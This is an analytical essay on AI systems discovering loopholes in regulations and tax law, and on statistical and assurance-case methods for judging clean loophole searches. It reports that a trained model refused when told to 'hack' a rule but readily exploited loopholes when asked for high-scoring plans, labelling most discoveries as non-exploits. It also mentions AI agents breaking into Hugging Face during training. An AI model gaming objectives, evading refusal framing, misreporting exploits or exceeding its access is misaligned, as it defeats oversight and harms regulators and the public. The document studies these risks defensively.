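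Other methods did better than training on both invented sets. In the synthetic environments, training recovered 51.95 per cent of the patches, against 52.39 per cent for combining and altering plans. In the fictional ones, it recovered 52.10 per cent, against 60.60 per cent for one-pass sampling. Liu and colleagues suggest that each invented environment centres on one planted loophole, so there is little left to find after that. They also found that training on the historical set alone worked better on the invented sets than training on those sets directly, by more than 15 percentage points at the best moment. Choosing that moment afterwards makes the result look better than it is, but the result still suggests that some of the skill carries over from one regulation to another.

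Four other AI models given the same training recovered between 46 and 52 per cent of the historical patches. Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, scored highest of the four.

### Memory, judges and the law

Qwen may have been trained on the news reports, court decisions and policy papers that describe the historical loopholes. In the drug-patent environment, its discoveries came in the same order as the real reforms, starting with a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and finally practices that no law yet limits but bills before Congress would. Those bills are public too, so a model trained on texts about the subject could produce the same sequence from memory, although Liu and colleagues treat the last group as evidence of novelty.

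The fictional environments are a better test. Nobody has written about amendments to the rules of those magical academies, so memory of particular cases cannot explain the recovery of half of the patches there. The fictional regulations were probably easier, though, because each was written around a known type of loophole.

Language models also did the scoring, and Liu and colleagues checked them against people. To decide whether a strategy matched a patch, Gemini compared the two texts. On 100 such pairs, it agreed with the human verdict 93 times. Half of the pairs were matches according to Gemini, so guessing would have agreed about 50 times, and the usual measure of agreement beyond chance is

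(0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86

where 1 would be perfect. Of the seven errors, three were false matches and four were missed ones, so they give no sign that the headline figure is badly inflated. In one false match, Gemini counted a plan to remove pre-ticked consent boxes as exploiting the loophole that a ban on such boxes had closed. The two human annotators disagreed with each other on 17 pairs, however, which shows that the question often has no obvious answer.

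Liu and colleagues acknowledge that broad plans may also get too much credit. One plan for cheap air travel matched nine of the ten amendments. It reads like a list of travel tips, and a plan that mentions many tricks can match many amendments without working out any of the tricks in detail.

An AI model trained against a simulator might learn the quirks of the simulator rather than those of the regulation. Annotators found the simulator's reading of the plans reasonable in 115 of 128 judgements. Liu and colleagues also had Qwen predict which plan in each of 441 pairs the simulator would score higher, showing each pair in both orders. It was right 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. They take this as evidence that Qwen was not simply writing plans to suit the simulator's scoring. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because training can shape what a model writes without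 enabling it to predict the scores.

The share of strategies that matched no known patch was 12.8 per cent in the historical environments and about a third in the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues call this share the "Novel True Positive Rate", but a strategy that matches no patch may simply not work, and the precision figure counts it as a failure. In another round of scoring, Gemini rated the feasibility of the trained model's strategies at 2.8 out of 4 in the historical environments and 1.9 in the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues say that legal experts would have to check any such strategy before anyone acted on it.

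### Safeguards that look for bad intentions

Qwen often refused when Liu and colleagues told it to hack the system and find a loophole, but almost never when they asked for a plan with a high score, even though the plans used loopholes. It also refused far more often in the synthetic environments than in the fictional ones, which contain the same loopholes in disguise. When asked to review its own discoveries, it classified only 37 per cent of them as exploits.

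Heavier penalties did not help much either. When Liu and colleagues multiplied every penalty in the scoring scheme by up to 20, Qwen took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of the historical ones. This is unsurprising, since using a loophole breaks no rule.

Changes to the training method had little effect. In three environments, ordinary training recovered 70 per cent of the patches on average, and the most effective change reduced this to 57 per cent by making Qwen's plans less varied. In one of these environments, recovery varied between 30 and 60 per cent across settings with no clear pattern, so small differences between the training changes are probably noise. Liu and colleagues did not test defences that an institution might use, such as formal verification of the rules or review by human experts.

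### A hundred rounds of patching

To see whether patches would eventually end the search, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five historical environments.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches in force at the end | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
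| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

New loopholes kept appearing throughout the 100 rounds. Many patches addressed a plan's wording or the way it had earned its score, but not the underlying mechanism, so later plans could use the same mechanism while sounding more compliant. Liu and colleagues conclude that the race between discovering loopholes and patching them has no stable end.

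The table suggests that patches worked better than this conclusion implies. The best score never came later than round 50, and in four of the five environments no plan passed in the last round. If each round still had six plans, only one of the final 30 passed. One round is a small sample, but the results suggest that the patches made loopholes rarer and less profitable without eliminating them. A long list of patches can also block honest plans, which may explain some of the drop, but the experiment did not measure how often this happened.

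A real legislature can make broader changes than the simulated one did, but it acts more slowly. Gemini patched one loophole at a time, while a legislature can rewrite the whole rule or add a standard. But each of Gemini's patches took effect before the next attempt. Ten years passed between the two real drug patent reforms that Qwen's discoveries mirrored, and Congress has still not enacted the third group of reforms.

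### Interpreting, completing and inventing tax strategies

Tax law offers a harder test, because experts can judge whether a complete strategy would work under the real statutes. *Shelter Check* (2022), by Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, proposed that Congress or the Treasury use AI to find strategies for minimising tax and block them before taxpayers use them. The same three researchers later tested how close AI models were to finding such strategies in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025).

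The researchers reconstructed 36 strategies that American taxpayers had used or could have used, most of them from the tax service's public list of abusive transactions. An expert needed at least nine hours to write out and verify each one. The researchers asked about two legal standards. A strategy is "correct" if it would succeed in court, and "viable" if it has a reasonable enough basis to avoid penalties when the taxpayer discloses it.

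| Task | AI models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a known strategy is correct, without an expert's analysis | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accepted 26, 22 and 31 of 36 |
| Judge whether a sabotaged strategy is viable | The same three | Wrongly accepted 12, 20 and 14 of 36 |
| Fill in one missing step | The same three | Top mark for slightly over half of the steps at best |
| Invent a strategy from legal texts, background facts and goals | o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Top mark for 11 and 7 of 36 |

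The researchers rewrote the sabotaged strategy steps until all three newer AI models rejected them, so the models' perfect score at rejecting sabotaged strategies means little. The errors on viability are more informative because they show a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt proposes, strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.

For the last task, an expert gave the top mark only if the strategy worked under the law supplied, met its goals and made basic commercial sense. It could differ completely from the known strategy. One of o1-preview's successful strategies appeared to be new. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found no record of it in court decisions, tax service documents or the other sources they searched. Somebody may have thought of it before, because advisers keep their plans secret. An expert's top mark also does not guarantee that a court would accept the strategy. This result is still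 much stronger evidence of a new loophole than a strategy that merely matches no entry in an answer key.

Memorisation is also less of a worry than in SocioHack. The public sources leave out the details needed to carry out a strategy. Both AI models also failed to earn the top mark on more than two-thirds of the cases, and if they had memorised the strategies, they could have repeated them.

AI models were poor at telling which of the invented strategies worked. When o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded a sample, their rankings had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.48 with the expert's, where 1 is perfect agreement. An AI system could therefore produce strategies much faster than it could reliably evaluate them, and many of the lawyers who can evaluate them charge over $1,000 an hour.

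### Searching the rules themselves

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, took an approach closer to model checking. They wrote selected tax and company laws of several countries as logical rules and simulated a multinational company that could open subsidiaries, license a patent to them or transfer its ownership. A search program then tried many sequences of these steps and calculated the profit after tax for each.

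The program did not need a description of any loophole. It compared company structures that earned revenue in all the same countries, on the assumption that their profits after tax should be roughly equal. Instead, some structures were much more profitable, and the rules they used most often pointed to provisions behind a notorious scheme that multinationals used until about 2020. A second program learned a description of the most profitable structures. It caught about two-thirds of them, and 83 per cent of those it flagged were right. (The paper labels the two-thirds figure "specificity", but its combined score works out only if this is the share caught.)

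The assumption of equal profit is a useful specification because a legislature can state it before knowing how anyone might violate it. But the researchers chose laws and company steps they knew were relevant to the scheme. The prototype shows that a search can recover a loophole once those laws and steps are in the model, not that it would find an unknown one in a whole tax code. Translating more laws into logical rules remains the main obstacle, and Fratrič and colleagues found that even larger language models did not do it well enough.

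### Why the scores differ so much

AI models scored far lower on another 2025 test. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) examined whether they could find flaws in the law that take effect at once, without a court case. In 2017, for example, several Australian politicians turned out to be ineligible for Parliament because they also held another country's citizenship, which the constitution had forbidden for members since 1901. The deputy prime minister had to resign, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. For the test, lawyers made small, plausible changes to existing statutes that broke something important, and six AI models had to identify the damage.

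The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 10 per cent of the planted flaws, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points, so its true rate could be anywhere from near zero to above 20 per cent. The other five scored between about 2 and 7 per cent. The test accepted only one answer for each statute, so a model that found a different but real flaw would have received no credit.

The 61 per cent in SocioHack, the 31 per cent for o1-preview's invented tax strategies, and the 10 per cent in Sadler and Sherburn measure different things. SocioHack allowed 60 plans per regulation and gave credit for touching on the right mechanism. The tax study required one complete strategy that would work in law. Sadler and Sherburn asked for a specific flaw that a lawyer had tried to hide. The results suggest that AI models are much better at naming a plausible way round a rule than at tracing how one clause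 undermines another.

The AI models in the tax study's last task date from 2024, and Liu and colleagues tested none of the strongest commercial systems. The nearest recent measurement is Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, which tests ordinary legal research but not the ability to find loopholes. Claude Opus 5 had the highest strict accuracy of 27 AI models, at 55 per cent. This suggests that even the leading systems of mid-2026 often get the law wrong. A loophole search can still succeed with many wrong answers if someone can recognise the right ones.

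### What regulators can do first

Only lawmakers can test a rule before it exists. A ministry could search a draft for loopholes in private for six months and publish only the repaired version. Liu and colleagues recommend using their method this way, and their results partly support the idea, since many of the amendments that Qwen recovered were originally made after real exploitation. People can also do the work by hand. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) examines the organisational and technical manoeuvres companies might use to avoid the European Union's AI Act. That exercise came after the Act had become law, and companies can read the findings as easily as regulators can. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their strategies to researchers at the US tax service and released only five to the public. None of these projects reports that a legislature closed a loophole in this way before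 its law took effect.

Regulators can also leave less room for new loopholes by using a licensing system that forbids everything it does not expressly permit. A company then cannot use an arrangement just because nobody thought to ban it. Like the gatekeeper for submitted programs, such a system blocks some harmless activity, so it would suit a few dangerous activities better than the whole economy.

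A third argument is that governments can use the same AI systems, and could reserve the strongest ones for themselves while drafting. The results for Qwen3.5-4B, a model that a small firm could run on its own equipment, count against relying on exclusive access. After brief training, it recovered half of the historical patches. A government's stronger system might find loopholes that the small one misses, but nobody has yet measured how many.

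### What regulated parties can do faster

Companies and their advisers can change an arrangement in days, while a legislature may need years, as the drug-patent reforms show. In Bloomberg Government's *A High-Tech Traffic Cop at the IRS Can Catch Tax Shelter Abusers* (2026), a former head of the US tax service says promoters advertise new ways to beat the system when they believe the service has stopped watching, and gives the example of a pandemic tax credit for employers. His account is better evidence of how fast schemes spread than of how people discover them, but AI could speed up both.

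Regulated parties also know more than the authorities, because they can read every published rule, while the authorities learn about a private arrangement only later, if at all. Tax authorities are using AI to narrow this gap. Israel plans to move from scanning 4 per cent of tax filings to scanning all of them, according to Mondaq's *From 4% Random Selection To 100% Audit Risk*. Such systems look for inconsistencies between a return and other records. They would find none for the couple who had 2,000 dollars of wages moved to the following year, because the couple's returns would be accurate.

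A regulator may be at a disadvantage because it must close every loophole, while the other side needs only one. A search as good as SocioHack's would still miss about four in ten known loopholes. The disadvantage is smaller if both sides use similar AI systems, because they will tend to find the same loopholes and the regulator can close those first. The harm from a missed loophole also depends on the rule. A tax loophole costs revenue until somebody closes it, and a court may cancel the advantage under an anti-avoidance rule. But if a rule is meant to prevent irreversible harm, closing a loophole after someone has used it may be too late.

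Courts could fall behind even where the law gives them broad powers. Legal standards suit rare arrangements, but AI systems could let thousands of people each devise a slightly different arrangement. If a tribunal needed weeks for each case, a backlog would build up, and people could keep using their arrangements until it ruled.

AI may matter more for making advice cheaper than for discovering new loopholes. Many rules work partly because getting round them costs more than it saves. The couple's arrangement saves them 1,200 dollars, so two hours with a lawyer who charges 1,000 dollars an hour would leave them worse off. If an AI system gives the same advice for a few dollars, the arrangement becomes worthwhile for them and for everybody in their position. The AI only has to apply a known loophole to an ordinary household. There is much better evidence that AI can reproduce known loopholes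 than that it can invent workable ones.

Regulators have to act to get most of their advantages, whereas advisers and their clients will get theirs as AI improves. Regulators are in the strongest position when a rule is new and narrow and its drafters have time to test it in private, and in the weakest when the law is already in force. American tax law alone runs to hundreds of thousands of pages of statutes, cases and guidance, which anyone with an AI system can already search for loopholes.

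## What does it show when a search finds no loophole?

Suppose a ministry tests a draft law in private for six months, using lawyers and the best AI systems it can get, and finds no loophole. A sceptic could still object to relying on the law:

1. People can do an enormous number of things under a set of rules, and loopholes are rare among them.
2. Future adversaries will be more numerous, more capable or more patient than the ministry's testers.
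3. One successful loophole may be enough to defeat the law's purpose.
4. Therefore, the testers' failure to find a loophole is little evidence that adversaries will fail too.

"Little evidence" could mean almost none or a fair amount, and for some kinds of search we can calculate how much.

The premises fit software well. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* points out that even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, programs written specifically for security, have had flaws that opened holes in the computers running them. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), put figures on the imbalance between attack and defence. Imagine an operating system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but there is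 only a 1 per cent chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson's printed figures, 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, would require 100 million hours.)

Anderson also describes some ways to avoid this problem. Many serious bugs may have a common cause that a single change can remove, or designers may be able to make the critical part of a system small enough that they can find every bug in it. A general anti-avoidance rule is meant to make such a change in tax law.

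### Zero failures in n trials

The simplest kind of search is a series of random trials. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, a clean run would be surprising. To find the value of p at which it would happen only 5 per cent of the time, we solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

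p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule works well when n is above 30. For example, if a platform processes 300 test payments without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, 300 payments without a failure would happen less than one time in 20.

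Doctors use the rule to interpret reports that nothing went wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were claiming that no patient had died or suffered complications after keyhole operations. The rule gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Drug regulators use it for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this use can make an unseen side effect appear more common than it is.

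Two of the regimes in the POLIS experiment produced no violations in 384 episodes, so the rule gives an upper limit of 3/384, or 0.8 per cent, on the violation rate. Abdullah X used a slightly more cautious formula, which gives just under 1 per cent. But the 384 episodes consisted of 96 scenarios, each given to four AI models. If the four models always behaved alike in the same scenario, there would be only 96 independent trials, and the limit would be about 3 per cent.

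Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A platform that handles a million payments a day could meet that standard and still average nearly one failure a day. The AI models' responses in all 5,280 simulated POLIS episodes cost about 3 dollars, so three million episodes at the same price would cost about 1,700 dollars. Writing enough different scenarios for the trials to count as independent would be harder.

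### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft engineers faced a more extreme version of the problem. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not unreasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

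They asked what an observer should conclude after watching a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the system will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for 1,000 more without failing. To have an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without one. An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can reach the same confidence with less testing, but most of that confidence then comes from the earlier reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, 1,000 hours of testing would justify expecting a million hours without failure only if the observer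 had essentially expected that before the test.

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

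They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than they normally run. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Some institutions are slow in this way. For example, a household files only one tax return a year. But somebody also has to check whether each result is right, and a tax expert may need hours to do that for one complicated arrangement.

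Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and concluded that their main argument still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned whether the simulation was accurate and the program that marked the results could be trusted. They also concluded that the numerical limit differs between systems, because it depends on what evidence people can collect. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends statistical testing, states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

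### When the attacker chooses the trial

All these calculations assume that future use will resemble the tests, but an attacker can make sure that it doesn't. Suppose a payment platform lets customers choose their own nine-digit reference numbers. It refunds any payment with one particular number, because its programmers used that number for test payments and forgot to remove the refund. Three million random trials have only a 0.3 per cent chance of hitting that number, so the tester will almost certainly report, correctly, that fewer than one random payment in a million goes wrong. But a customer who learns the number can get a refund every time.

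The POLIS results contain a milder example. Every violation under the less successful guard came from the 96 episodes built around its weakness. A tester who left them out would have seen no violations in the other 288 episodes, and the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 1 per cent for the violation rate. In the omitted episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 committed violations in 18 out of 24.

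Even without an attacker, a failure rate measured in one environment may not apply in another. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of operating systems, whose reliability varies greatly between sites. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so they could not use a result from one to predict reliability in another.

When a system faces an adversary, whether the adversary can find a loophole matters more than how often ordinary use would run into one. A better test is an adversarial search, in which people or AI systems try to find loopholes. If the search finds nothing, we need to know how likely it was to find a loophole if one existed.

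### Planting loopholes to measure a search

When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Planting loopholes is one way to measure how thorough a loophole search is. Someone outside the search team adds loopholes to a copy of the rulebook without telling the team what they are. The share the team finds estimates its chance of finding a real one. Researchers can also restore loopholes that legislatures have closed, as Liu and colleagues did in SocioHack, where the trained AI model found 61 per cent of them.

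Suppose a search finds 61 per cent of loopholes, and we think a rulebook is equally likely to contain exactly one loophole or none. Out of 200 such rulebooks, 100 would have a loophole. The search would find 61 of these loopholes and miss 39, so it would find nothing in 139 rulebooks, including the 100 without a loophole. When the search finds nothing, the chance of a loophole therefore falls from 50 per cent to 28 per cent (39 out of 139).

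If π is the chance of a loophole before the search and d is the share of loopholes that the search finds, the chance after a clean search is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

| Share of loopholes the search finds | Chance of a loophole if it was 50% before | Chance of a loophole if it was 90% before |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 61% | 28% | 78% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% |

The starting probability matters a lot. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people who have seen no failures should base this probability on everything they know, because supposedly neutral starting points can lead to conflicting advice. A ministry that has found loopholes in most of its earlier tax laws has little reason to start by assuming a 50 per cent chance that the next one has a loophole.

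A clean search is much stronger evidence against many loopholes than against one. If a rulebook contained ten, and the search had an independent 61 per cent chance of finding each, it would miss all of them only about once in 12,000 attempts. A clean search can therefore nearly rule out a rulebook full of loopholes that are as easy to find as the planted ones, but it leaves a considerable chance that one remains.

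A second search helps if it differs enough from the first. Suppose there is a 28 per cent chance that a loophole exists after the first search. If a second search had an independent 61 per cent chance of finding that loophole and also found nothing, the figure would fall to 13 per cent. If the second search used the same AI model and overlooked the same things, the figure would stay at 28 per cent.

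The 61 per cent is probably too high for undiscovered loopholes, because known ones may be easier to find than average and the AI model may have read about them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the historical amendments do not cover every possible loophole. In Sadler and Sherburn's test with planted legal flaws, the best AI model found only 10 per cent, so if that model searched a rulebook and found nothing, this would be very weak evidence that the rulebook has no loopholes.

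Testers also need to plant enough loopholes. A team that finds all ten planted loopholes could still miss up to 26 per cent of loopholes of that kind, based on the 5 per cent calculation behind the rule of three. (The shortcut 3/n is too rough for a number this small.) Planting more loopholes can reduce this uncertainty, but it cannot show that they are as hard to find as the real ones.

### Two teams and 25 loopholes

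Another method, capture-recapture, uses only real loopholes that searchers find. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, put them back and see what share of a later catch is marked.

For a rulebook, two teams search separately. Suppose one finds 20 loopholes and the other finds 15, with 12 in common. The larger list includes 12 of the 15 on the smaller one, or 80 per cent. If it includes 80 per cent of all the loopholes in the rulebook as well, then the total is

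20 / 0.8 = (20 × 15) / 12 = 25

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different loopholes, so about two remain.

This estimate depends on deciding when two descriptions refer to the same loophole. The two people who checked the matches in SocioHack disagreed on 17 of 100 pairs. If our teams really had only ten loopholes in common, the estimated total would be 30. Together they would have found 25 of those, leaving five to find instead of two.

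Shared blind spots cause a more serious error. Suppose the rulebook contains ten more loopholes that neither team could have found, perhaps because both relied on the same AI model. Their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 25, but the true total would be 35.

Teams can miss the same loopholes without communicating. Suppose a rulebook has 20 easy loopholes and 20 hard ones, and each team finds 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. On average, each finds 20 loopholes and they have about 16 in common, so the estimated total is about 24, although there are 40. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem in systems that run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, in the hope that they will not all fail at once. An input that makes one version fail is probably difficult, so the others are more likely to fail on it too. Experiments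 suggested that using several versions improved reliability, but much less than if the failures had been independent.

The overlap that spoils the estimate can help a defender. In the example with 40 loopholes, each team finds only half of them. But if an attacker with the same strengths and weaknesses finds one, there is an 82 per cent chance that a given team has already found it. In Anderson's example the chance is only 1 per cent, partly because Anderson assumes that every bug is equally hard to find. The defender loses this protection when an attacker uses a different method, because the other 20 loopholes may be easy to find that way.

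Capture-recapture cannot help the ministry that found nothing, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero when both teams' lists are empty. The ministry would have to plant loopholes to learn how good its search was.

### Centuries of real attacks

Defenders of existing institutions can reply that the most demanding search has already taken place. For centuries, people with much to gain have looked for ways around contract, property and tax law, and these institutions still work well enough for most people to rely on them. This record avoids a weakness of random testing because real attackers chose their own methods.

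That record does include failures, however. Tax law has survived partly because courts and legislatures kept closing loopholes, and because no single loophole cost the state all its revenue. The record is therefore better evidence that institutions can recover from loopholes than that they have none. It is also incomplete, because people who find a profitable loophole have good reason to keep quiet about it, and institutions that collapsed are easy to overlook.

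New institutions can borrow only a little confidence from similar ones. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next use succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If 18 trading platforms with the same design had all turned out to be safe, the chance that the next one is safe would be 19/20, or 95 per cent. This estimate has been regarded as optimistic because it assumes that the new platform is like the old ones.

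Years of repairs also tend to leave the rarer faults, because programmers who fix each fault as it appears usually remove the frequent ones first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a military-style command and control system, in which the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

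Old laws may likewise contain many loopholes that past attackers were unlikely to find. If so, the number of attempts matters more than the number of years. Suppose an institution has lasted 300 years without a fatal failure. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, it has an even chance of surviving another 300 years of similar attacks. If AI agents made 1,000 times as many attempts a year, they would make 300 years' worth in about 110 days. A loophole that people would have found once in 5,000 years would be found about once every five years. These figures assume that the new attempts are as varied and skilful as the old ones. Thousands of copies of one AI model trying similar ideas would find fewer loopholes, while a more capable model could find more.

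Cheaper attackers would also try exploits that were never worth a lawyer's fee, and the record contains little evidence about those. Defenders can use AI to make repairs faster, but this helps less where a repair needs a new law or a court case.

An institution's record also depends on the arrangements around it. Anderson compared fraud at cash machines in several countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, and the banks became careless. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Similarly, contract law works partly because a court can find people who break their promises and seize their assets, so it may work less well against an AI agent with no identifiable owner.

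*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, makes a more radical objection. It imagines a city where the law gives most of the property to mice, and predicts that the human residents would end up with nearly all the power, even if nobody could foresee how or when. Closing loopholes would not answer this objection, because a much stronger party might stop accepting the law at all. But the analogy depends on an enormous difference in ability and on the stronger party having a common interest in changing the law. Neither condition holds for AI agents of roughly human ability whose owners compete with one another and can be sued.

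For those agents, the historical record is most useful where each attempt still requires something that AI does not make much easier, such as a physical delivery, a large deposit or an appearance in court. It is much weaker evidence about an online platform where an agent can open an account, try a loophole and start again within seconds.

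## What evidence could justify relying on an institution without a proof?

The operator of a new online market for AI agents has no long track record, and even a good search for loopholes can miss some. The operator must still decide whether to open the market, and clients must decide whether to trust it with their money. Engineers in safety-critical industries such as nuclear power face similar decisions, and one of their tools is the assurance case. It sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for the claim, the argument connecting the two, and the assumptions and doubts that could defeat it. When the claim concerns safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context".

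A claim that an institution is safe should specify the context in which it operates. Evidence from a market that handles 10,000 dollars may be of little use in judging the same market when it handles 10 million, because larger sums attract more skilled thieves.

### Confidence as the removal of doubts

In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed a way to judge how much confidence an assurance case deserves. Engineers now call the method eliminative argumentation. It follows Francis Bacon's idea that we become more confident in a claim as we remove reasons to doubt it.

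Goodenough and colleagues call a reason for doubt a defeater and distinguish three kinds. Suppose someone argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, for example that Tweety is a penguin. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for example that Tweety is actually a bat. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is true. For example, Tweety might belong to a species that flies but be too young to fly.

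Their main example is the claim that nobody could misread the markings on a medical device's keypad. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and the logs show no mistakes by users. There are six possible doubts about this evidence. The experts might have reviewed an old design or done the review badly. The logs might be inaccurate, or cover too few trials, unusual users or unusual conditions. The engineers have answered all but the doubts about unusual users and unusual conditions, so their confidence is 4|6, read as "four out of six". This is neither a fraction nor a probability. Goodenough and colleagues care mostly about the two open doubts, because those are the remaining reasons to question the claim.

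One objection to assurance cases is that they invite confirmation bias, because the people who write them usually want to launch the system. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, a paper from BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars and other machines, describes eliminative argumentation as a remedy. The company asks its engineers to argue that the system is unsafe, so that their bias helps them find faults. This is the company's own account, and an engineer with a deadline could still list only the doubts she knows how to answer.

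Unknown doubts are a harder problem. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, writes that an eliminative argument "identifies all sources of doubt". According to the more cautious 2013 paper, people can always raise further doubts. Its keypad example includes the doubt that the engineers may have overlooked some design errors. They can never fully remove this doubt. In practice, they stop when nobody can think of another credible doubt.

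The risks that people find credible change over time. According to Trail of Bits, the cryptocurrency industry did not consider rounding errors a significant risk in 2021, the year the firm gave Balancer its warning of "undetermined severity". An eliminative case would have kept that warning listed as an open doubt, but somebody would still have had to decide to delay the launch because of it.

### Safety cases for AI

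In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues described the debate over safety cases for the most advanced AI systems as "nascent". OpenAI published a statement about its own training six months later, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The statement, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, says that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

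Some of OpenAI's guidelines for training AI safely resemble eliminative argumentation. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone who did not write the case for a training run writes a "dissent report" looking for holes in it, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a discovery such as a security flaw might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of the finished model.

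In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praises the list but worries about any approach that depends on listing risks. In thezvi's view, following every guideline would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. By November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. This is the company's own account of its process, and it does not show how good the safety cases are.

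AI also makes an assurance case harder to keep up to date. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases are designed for systems and evidence that stay fairly stable, with people managing any changes. An AI agent may change whenever its developers update the model, prompt or tools. Other AI systems may select or summarise the evidence, and changes may come faster than people can revise the argument.

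A case can at least list what it assumes without evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for an AI coding agent at a company it calls RobotCorp. RobotCorp vouches for its configuration of the agent but not for the underlying Gemini 2.5 agent. The case also relies on the internet, the legal environment and the person who makes the final decision, without evidence about any of them.

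Nobody seems to have published a full safety case for a market or any other system whose agents belong to different owners. Reid and colleagues supply parts of one. For each risk they examine, they identify who could act on it, and they describe the gap where no existing organisation could.

### A case for a small market

Suppose 100 clients each deposit $10,000 in a new market. Each client has an AI agent that buys services such as translation and data cleaning, within the client's budget and instructions. The market's operator claims that over the next three months, nobody will take a client's money except as payment for a service the client's instructions cover. The table lists the main doubts about this claim.

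| Doubt | Kind | Evidence that could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The software pays without a valid order | Rebutting | A proof about the payment code |
| The market runs a different version of the code from the one in the proof | Undermining | Monitoring of the proof's assumptions |
| Payments that match orders can still cheat clients | Undercutting | An independent adversarial search |
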